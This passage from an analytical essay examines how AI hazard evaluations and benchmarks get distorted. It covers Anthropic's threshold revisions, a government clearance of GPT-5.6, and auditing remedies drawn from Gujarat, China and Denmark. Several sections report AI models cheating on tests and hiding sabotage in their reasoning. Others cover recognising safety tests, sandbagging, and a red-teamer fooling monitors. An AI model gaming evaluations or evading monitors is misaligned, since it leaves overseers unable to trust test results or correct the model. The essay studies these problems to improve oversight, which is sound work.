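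MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous version, found that the CB-2 decision was based mostly on trials run by people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Trials with experts are closer to real use than exam questions, but they have few participants, and their results depend on who takes part and who marks the reports. An outsider with access to the model can repeat an automated test in an afternoon, but would have to recruit experts again to repeat the expert trial.

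### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic reworded CB-2 on 26 May 2026. The table compares the earlier definition, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), with the current one.

| | From February 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps to make and use a weapon | Takes the place of a scarce specialist |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
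| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The first change makes the threshold harder to reach, because a model can help a great deal without replacing a specialist. The last makes it easier to reach, because a less destructive weapon now counts. The middle change could have either effect, since a better-equipped team needs less from the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the new definition narrower. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic presented the revision as a clarification. That word seems too mild, because the revision altered both the kind of help and the amount of harm that the threshold requires.

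The new wording may have affected later decisions. In the Mythos 5.2 trial, the evidence that the model helped was much stronger than the evidence that it could replace a specialist. Even so, the model might not have crossed the old threshold, which also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19.

On 9 June, two weeks after the change, Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Mythos 5 and described its finding that the model remained below CB-2 as a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. The timing is suspicious, because a company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would have had good reason to rewrite it then. But an honest company would have had good reason too, because a vague definition does little harm while models are far below it and has to be made precise when they come close.

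Anthropic has made other changes at convenient times or in convenient directions. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help would lead to further tests instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, it changed the standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk.

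Other changes made the policy more demanding. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for helping state weapons programmes in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. The changes therefore don't show a steady weakening of the policy, and outsiders can check this only because Anthropic publishes its old versions with a log of changes. In Cairo the law kept the mark at sixteen cubits while the river bed rose, but a developer that writes its own threshold can change it without falsifying any test results.

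### The dispute over automated research

Anthropic has had even more trouble defining when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In February 2026 the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April the company specified that it meant progress in the abilities of AI models, not in researchers' productivity. In the current policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, so progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress.

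In July Anthropic added a requirement that the actual rate of progress double, or that Anthropic expect it to. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the old rate. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady rate may stay steady. A model can also cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

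A month later, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that in November the testing organisation METR estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz strongly objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

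The figure of 1.9 can't be compared directly with the threshold, close as the two appear, because it describes how much faster research goes inside one company, while the threshold concerns how fast models improve. According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress, since they may still have to wait for computing power, so even a figure of 3 would not have settled whether the threshold had been reached.

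METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical of the previous report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in February that this risk was very low.

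Crossing this threshold would put heavier obligations on Anthropic than crossing CB-2. The company must get an outside review if it removes important information from the published risk report. It must also delay its models in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. The incentive to stay below the threshold is therefore probably strongest for automated research, where Anthropic's judgement has also met serious outside disagreement. Shading would produce that pattern, but so would honest disagreement about a quantity that nobody knows how to measure. METR did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith.

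### Reasons to admit a danger

Developers sometimes classify a model as more dangerous than they can prove it to be. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with weapons, so it released the model under its stricter safeguards. It later treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and did the same with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Under this approach developers gain much less from weak testing, because an inconclusive result triggers the safeguards.

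Anthropic has handled doubt differently at the higher threshold, CB-2. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model had not reached CB-2, and the company acted on that judgement. The evidence may simply have been further from the threshold. But caution also takes less work at CB-1, since the company has already built the classifiers and can apply them to each new model.

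Anthropic has also published findings that hurt it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it raised its February estimate of the risk. This is evidence against a general habit of concealment, but it is weak evidence of how the company resolves close calls.

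Concealment is harder because many staff read the risk reports. Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees must see each report in full, and staff can report breaches anonymously. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. Shading a report would require many of these people to go along with the shading or keep quiet. Until July 2026, however, Anthropic had promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some of the material was highly sensitive.

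Liability and reputation also discourage shading. Suppose shading a test lets a company release a model two months early, which is worth $500 million to it, and a disaster caused by the model would cost it $50 billion. Shading is then profitable only if it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the disaster cost the public $5 trillion, the company would still lose only $50 billion, so it would accept an added risk up to a hundred times larger than the public should.

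A frightening result can even help sell a model, because it suggests that the model is powerful. Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted biomedical researchers, who would presumably be attracted to a model that did fifteen days' work in two. Such a company has reasons both to play down its biology results and to advertise them. The US order of June 2026 that cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 strengthened the reason to play them down, since it showed that a government might act on a model's reputation for danger.

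### The government review of GPT-5.6

A government that tests models has no sales to protect, but it still depends on tests that show what a model would do in use. *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* (Callahan, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 the United States cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for public release, under a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to models before release. OpenAI released the model on 9 July. By then, three outside testers had found reasons to distrust its test results.

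METR concluded that none of its figures for the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it tested, was a robust measurement, because the model had cheated so often. Cheating makes it unclear whether a figure is too high or too low. Testers overstate the model's ability if they count a task it completed by cheating as a success, but they may understate it if they count the task as a failure, because the model might have managed it honestly.

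The UK's AI Security Institute found that monitors that saw only the model's actions were significantly less reliable than monitors that could read its reasoning. In 76% of the cases where the model actively continued an act of sabotage, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar lesson from Anthropic, where a METR researcher playing a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

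Callahan does not accuse the government of negligence, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The findings concern how much the public can learn from a clearance, and they don't show that this clearance was wrong or that anyone shaded the review.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training rewards models for satisfying graders, and a model that has learned to look for what graders reward may also do so in a safety test.

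Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of ordinary cases, recognises a share *w* of the test cases, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The tester will then observe:

- observed misbehaviour = *m* × (1 − *w*)

If *m* is 10% and *w* is 40%, the test shows 6%. A tester who knew *w* could divide 6% by 0.6 to recover the true 10%, just as a payer who knows how much a measurer exaggerates can subtract that amount.

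*w* is hard to measure. Apollo Research, the third outside tester, found statements that the model might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate was not necessarily an improvement, because the newer model might recognise tests just as often while its output mentions this less.

The evidence is too weak to support Callahan's conclusion that the model had learned to hide its awareness. At the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did think more often than its predecessor about how it would be graded. But a model can think about its grade in an ordinary programming exercise without suspecting a safety test, so both trends could be real.

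Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the version that matters most for a hazard evaluation because it hides an ability instead of a habit. A model might sandbag even if its developer never trained it to. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers were looking for in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it was completely wrong in about 70% of those samples and chose a strategy that did not serve its purpose. Such a failed attempt may leave the score roughly right or push it in an unintended direction.

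A model that recognises when it is being tested can make its developer's results look better even if the developer has done nothing dishonest, much as leaked answers can raise a benchmark score by accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. A developer that knows this but reports a clean result without the warning would be shading it.

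### Limits set on a single number

One response to so much judgement is to regulate something easier to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

- operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training it on 8 trillion tokens takes about 0.96 × 10²⁵, which is below. A developer can therefore avoid the presumption by training slightly less, which changes the model and involves no false report.

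Proxy drift is a greater problem for this kind of limit. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, after two years 10²⁵ operations would achieve what once took nine times as many, so a fixed limit would let through increasingly capable models.

A limit could instead apply to a measurement of the finished model, such as its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a developer that wanted to stay within the limit would want a higher figure.

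But perplexity would be easy to game. A developer could blend its model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a large vocabulary. If the model had given the right word a probability of one half, the blend would give it about one quarter, and perplexity would double from 2 to about 4. The most likely word would stay the same, and anyone who removed the guesses would have the original model back.

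Such a limit might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Versions of o3 increasingly followed their grader's preferences during this kind of training, so the limit could make the results of other safety tests harder to trust.

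## What makes a paid-for score harder to distort?

The best evidence on how to keep measurers honest comes from industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factory owners want low readings, as AI developers do in hazard evaluations. Each factory in Gujarat chose and paid the auditor who took its readings. In a two-year experiment, researchers replaced that arrangement at about half of the factories they studied.

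### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times to sample wastewater and chimney gases. As safeguards, the court that created the system required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, limited firms to auditing the same factory for three years in a row, and allowed auditors who file false reports to be stripped of their certificates. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

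Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
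3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, where auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the repeats showed that only 41% did. The share of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself was 73% for the auditors and 19% for the repeats.

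Without the repeat readings, this bunching would not have proved misreporting. Factories might have cleaned up just enough to pass, or the regulator might have set the limit to suit them, but then the repeat readings would have bunched below the limit too. The repeats also included more very low readings than the auditors' reports, so some auditors apparently made clean factories look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

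Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported passes 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements showed. Under the new rules the excess was about 5 points, a fall of 81%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported fewer passes under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated factories received all four together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating them would do little if factories could still hire the most lenient firm.

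Honest reports also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Factories therefore seem to have cut pollution to avoid the penalties that honest reports could bring.

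### Automatic monitors and outside records

China's central government used to rely on city officials to report how dirty their own air was. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), an automatic monitoring programme introduced in 2014 revealed how far they had understated it. Cities switched on different days, so *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) could compare reports from just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

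The air is unlikely to have become dirtier on the very day each city automated its monitor. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier reports had shown about 74% of the true level (1 ÷ 1.35). Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities, which a difference between old and new equipment would not easily explain. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch, so residents had probably taken too few precautions when they relied on the false figures.

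People can still tamper with an automatic monitor, even though no official writes down the number. The rain gauges in Colorado sent their readings automatically, and the conspirators falsified them with cake pans and silicone.

A tax authority can't measure someone's income directly, but it can ask a third party for the figure. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers for *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), and the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. Evasion was close to zero for income that someone else, such as an employer, had also reported, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties also reported.

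Third-party reports work when the third party has its own records and gains little from a false figure. Few third parties in AI naturally meet both conditions. A company that rents out computers could report how much computation a developer used for training, which would help to enforce the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations. This would not work for a developer that owns its data centres. Nobody outside the developer automatically has a record of what a model can do, either.

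### Who selects and pays AI auditors?

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The commitments are voluntary, and "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

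In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed dates for carrying out the accord (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

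The table compares this plan with the two systems in Gujarat and with existing tests of AI models.

| Arrangement | Who selects the measurer | Who pays | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent colleges, one reading in five |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Nobody named in the list of commitments |
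| A developer's own hazard evaluations | The developer | The developer | Outside testers, if the developer gives them access |
| US government review before release | The government | Presumably the government | Outside testers, if the developer gives them access |

The accord resembles Gujarat's old rules in how auditors are selected and paid, and those rules produced false passes on a large scale. It is weaker in some ways, because Gujarat's auditors needed a certificate and reported to a regulator that could close a factory, while the accord's list of commitments includes neither a certificate nor a penalty. The list also doesn't specify what the auditors will examine. If they check only whether a company follows its own procedures, they may never test a model.

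Who selects the auditor greatly affects how large the penalty for a false report must be. Suppose an AI company pays its auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the contract for five more years if its reports are favourable. An honest but unfavourable report then costs the auditor $10 million. If re-checks catch one false report in five, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make honesty worthwhile. If somebody else assigns the auditor and pays the same fee whatever it finds, the auditor no longer loses $10 million by reporting honestly, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

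The auditors under the accord may still report honestly. A well-known audit firm has a reputation to protect, and six prominent companies attract more attention than hundreds of textile mills. But an auditor with only a few possible clients also has more to lose by offending one of them.

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and developers have good reason to vet anyone who sees their secrets. One compromise would let a company reject an auditor on security grounds but not choose the replacement. The companies could pay into a common fund, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests.

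The bills before the US Congress raise the same issue. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, developers would not choose the government evaluators, but the independence of the testing organisations in the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would depend largely on who picks and pays them.

### Giving every model the same practice

An honest auditor can still report a misleading score if a developer has trained its model for the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, examine this problem as a contest. Each developer has a model of a certain underlying quality and can raise its score through extra training on tasks like those in the benchmark, which is called tuning. The developer's payoff is:

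- payoff = reward for its rank − cost of tuning

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no developer could do better by changing only its own amount of tuning. Suppose first place pays 100 coins and second place 20, and model A is slightly better than model B. If neither developer tunes, B's developer can take first place by spending 10 coins on tuning, and first place pays 80 more than second. A's developer then tunes a little to win it back, and B's developer tunes more. Once taking the lead would cost B's developer more than 80 coins, it does better to stop tuning altogether. A's developer can then save money by stopping too, which gives B's developer a reason to start again.

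Chen and colleagues prove that a stable outcome exists only if nobody tunes and nobody can profitably overtake the model just above. For every pair of neighbours on the leaderboard, this requires:

- cost of overtaking ≥ difference in reward between the two ranks

On an ordinary leaderboard the best models are often very close together, so this condition generally fails. A leaderboard that settled would rank the models correctly, so the danger is that developers never stop tuning and the ranking at any moment may depend on who tuned last. The proof assumes that each developer chooses a definite amount of tuning, so it leaves open whether a stable pattern could exist if developers varied the amount at random.

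Under one remedy, tune-before-test, the organiser trains every model on the same sample of benchmark tasks before testing it. The first few examples usually help a model a great deal and later ones much less, so a developer that has already trained its model on such tasks gains little more, while the others catch up. The developer then has to do far more work to overtake a better model.

For one pair of models, the paper estimates that the weaker one needs about 13.7 training steps to catch up when nobody has practised, and that the stronger one learns about three times as fast. If both have the same lowest and highest possible scores, the paper's learning curve implies:

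- further steps needed to overtake ≈ 14.7 × (1 + *d*)³ − (1 + *d*)

Here *d* is the number of steps that the organiser gives both models.

| Steps given to both models | Further steps the weaker model needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 116 |
| 2 | 394 |
| 3 | 937 |
| 4 | 1,833 |

If the better rank is worth as much as 1,000 steps of training, four steps of common practice remove the reason to tune. These figures are rough, and elsewhere the paper gives 18 steps as the smallest gap between neighbours before tuning.

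In their main case study, Chen and colleagues trained models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 family on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Without common practice before the test, 18 training steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change it. At eight examples per step, the organiser would supply 24,000 examples and the developer would need about three million.

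Nobody actually ran those 384,668 steps. Chen and colleagues extended curves that they had fitted to shorter training runs, and the estimate comes from one benchmark and one family of models, with size standing in for quality. The proof that common practice restores a correct and stable ranking also depends on several conditions:

- With equal practice, a better model scores higher.
- Practice brings smaller and smaller gains and eventually reaches a ceiling.
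- The higher the target score, the further the weaker model lags behind in the practice it needs (or at least the lag does not shrink).
- Each additional unit of practice costs the developer at least as much as the one before.
- A tie does not favour the weaker model.

These are plausible for models from one family. They are less certain for models from different companies, since one model may start ahead while another learns faster. The organiser must also be able to train every model, and a company that keeps its model on its own computers may refuse. Giving every model the same practice does not remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the test's answers. It also costs money and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, may confuse what a model can do with how quickly it can learn. A customer who uses the model without extra training cares mainly about what it can do.

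### Keeping the test secret

A published test also gives developers no reason to improve abilities it leaves out. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues consider an evaluator that knows only some of the abilities that matter to society and a developer that may know others. Suppose ten languages matter equally and the evaluator has tests for four. If it publishes the list, a developer that cares only about its score will train only for those four.

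Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test that leaves out an ability can guarantee the best result, because that ability may matter a lot. Their proof covers the worst case. In practice, training a model in four of ten languages may also improve its performance in the other six.

If the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one test at random, the developer has to train for everything that might come up. A developer that considers all ten languages equally likely will train for all ten, including six that the evaluator could never have tested. The method therefore works best when the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. Truong and colleagues prove that:

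- loss to society ≤ 4 × *B* × distance

The loss is how far the developer's model falls short of the best one it could have built. The distance ranges from 0, if the developer expects tests in proportion to what matters, to 1, if it expects only tests that don't matter. If the developer thinks only nine of the ten languages could come up, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*, where *B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any single task.

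Secrecy wears out because each round reveals some of the tasks. Truong and colleagues write |*F*| for the number of tasks that matter and *m* for the number revealed so far, and limit the loss as follows:

1. At first, the developer's expectations match what matters and carry as much weight as |*F*| observations.
2. After *m* revealed tasks, a share *m*/(*m* + |*F*|) of its expectations rests on what it has seen.
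3. The distance can't be larger than that share.
4. The loss is therefore at most 4*Bm*/(*m* + |*F*|).

The table works this out for 1,000 tasks.

| Round | Limit on the loss if each round reveals 10 tasks | Limit if each round reveals 1 task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04*B* | 0.004*B* |
| 10 | 0.36*B* | 0.04*B* |
| 20 | 0.67*B* | 0.08*B* |
| 33 | 0.99*B* | 0.13*B* |
| 34 | 1.01*B* (no information) | 0.13*B* |

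The loss can never exceed *B*, because no task's score can change by more than that. The formula therefore adds no information once *m* exceeds a third of |*F*|. If each round reveals 10 tasks, this happens in round 34, or after about eight months on a weekly leaderboard. The test may still be useful then, because the formula gives an upper limit on the loss, not a forecast of it.

The limit also depends heavily on the first step. The starting belief, as the paper writes it, appears to carry the weight of only one observation instead of |*F*|. If so, the limit would exceed *B* after a single revealed task.

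Revealing fewer tasks in each round slows the leak but makes scores less reliable. If a model passes half of all tasks, its score on five random ones has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is far too large to rank similar models. With 100 tasks the standard error falls to five points, but each round reveals twenty times as many tasks.

An evaluator can counteract the leak by adding tests for abilities it has neglected, which it may learn about from users' complaints or from reviews of its coverage. Truong and colleagues calculate how many tasks to reveal per round, *k*, when the evaluator shifts a share *ρ* of its testing towards such gaps each round:

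- *k* = *σa* / (√*a* − *σ*), where *a* = *ρ* × |*F*|

*σ* measures how much scores vary between tasks, and is 0.5 when a model passes half of them. With 1,000 tasks and *ρ* at 0.1, *a* is 100 and the best *k* is about five. If *ρ* doubles, the best *k* rises to about seven, so an evaluator that updates its test faster can reveal more. However, the formula gives noise and leakage equal weight, and when *k* is five, scores have a standard error of about 22 points, which would make a leaderboard of little use to customers.

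Truong and colleagues also simulated the contest, using 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Random hidden tests brought the simulated developer close to the best outcome if it knew about most of the relevant skills and had enough sample tasks. The loss kept growing unless there were updates, in which case it rose at first and then fell. Real evaluators may update too slowly for the loss to fall. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

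Secrecy also makes a test harder for outsiders to check. FutureHouse could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because its reviewers could read the questions. With a hidden test, customers have to trust the operator, who may have financial interests too. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record the questions during the test. The ARC Prize organisers avoid this by running the programs themselves.

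### Changing what depends on the number

A payer can also reduce distortion by lowering the stakes. In the cost-of-lying model, halving a payment per unit halves the exaggeration, but it also halves the reward for real improvement. A developer can lower its own stakes in a hazard evaluation by preparing the safeguards before the test, so that it loses little if the model scores high. However, it may pay for safeguards the model turns out not to need.

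Graded payments remove the jump at a threshold. In the earlier example, 120 floods were spread evenly between 13 and 19 cubits, and the keeper's *c* was 2. The payment could rise evenly from nothing at 14 cubits to one coin at 18, instead of jumping to one coin at 16.

| | One coin at 16 cubits | Graded from 14 to 18 cubits |
|---|---|---|
| Floods misreported | 20 | About 80 |
| Largest exaggeration | 1 cubit | ⅛ cubit |
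| Total exaggeration | 10 cubits | About 10 cubits |
| Extra payment from lying | 20 coins | About 2.5 coins |

A graded payment does not reduce the total exaggeration here, and it gives the keeper a reason to misreport many more floods. But his lies earn him only an eighth as much, and the payer can correct most reports by subtracting an eighth of a cubit. Each false report brings the keeper at most 1/64 of a coin after the cost of lying, so even a slight reluctance to lie could keep him honest.

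The same idea applies to leaderboards. If only first place pays, and it pays 100 coins, overtaking the leader is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 100. If the reward instead falls by 10 coins with each rank, a developer gains only 10 by moving up one place, so it has no reason to tune its model if doing so costs 18. But customers and investors decide most of these rewards, and an organiser can't make them care less about who is first. Even when a decision seems to have no middle option, such as whether to release a model, a developer can start with a few vetted users and admit more as evidence accumulates.

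Using several instruments makes tampering harder. Suppose five sensors near Paris all show 18 °C and someone heats one of them by 5 °C. The average rises by 1 °C, but the median, or middle reading, stays at 18 °C. To move the median, someone would have to heat three sensors. That is harder but still possible, since the farmers in Colorado interfered with several gauges.

Several AI tests can protect a ranking in the same way, but only if the payer chooses them in advance and publishes every result, so that the developer can't pick the flattering ones. The tests also need different weaknesses, because a model that can recognise one laboratory's safety tests may recognise another's, and then both results will be wrong in the same way.

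### Which remedy fits which distortion?

Field evidence supports the first three remedies in the table. The other entries follow from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Misreporting | Tampering | Selective reporting | Shading | When a low score pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditor with re-checks | Strong | Partial | Strong if the auditor files every reading | Partial | Worked in Gujarat |
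| Automatic instrument | Strong | None | Strong if it sends every reading | Strong | Worked in China |
| Third-party report | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | Worked in Denmark |
| Same tuning for every model | None | None | None | None | Outside the proof |
| Hidden random test | None | Partial | None unless the evaluator publishes every result | None | May help |
| Lower stakes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Works the same way |
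| Graded payment | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Works the same way |
| Several instruments | Partial | Strong | Worse if the measurer picks among them | Partial | Works the same way |

Common tuning and hidden tests were designed for AI and mainly address gaming. Neither prevents anyone from falsifying or suppressing the result. The methods from Gujarat and China would prevent that, but they would not detect a model trained narrowly for the benchmark, because its score would be a correct reading. A leaderboard that affects large sums of money therefore needs both kinds of remedy.

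All three field studies concerned people who wanted a low figure (factory owners, city officials and taxpayers), which is encouraging for hazard evaluations. But chemists have standard ways to sample wastewater, while a hazard tester has to decide how hard to push a model. A second tester who copied a half-hearted procedure would get the same low score and appear to confirm it. Second testers therefore need the freedom, time and access to try harder than the first team did.

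Chen and colleagues assume that a higher rank pays more, so their proof does not cover hazard evaluations. Extra training by the evaluator could still help in those evaluations, because it may bring out an ability that the developer or the model has held back. But the training would also make the model better at something dangerous, and the evaluator would have to guard the resulting model.

Keeping secret which dangerous ability a hazard evaluation will test could lead a developer that wants a low score to make its model less dangerous. The developer would have to guard against every dangerous ability it can think of. This might not work if the model can tell a test from ordinary use, because it could then behave safely only when tested. Gujarat's factories had a similar opportunity, because they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. The colleges'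 repeat visits came without warning, and an evaluator could imitate them by mixing test questions into a model's ordinary traffic.
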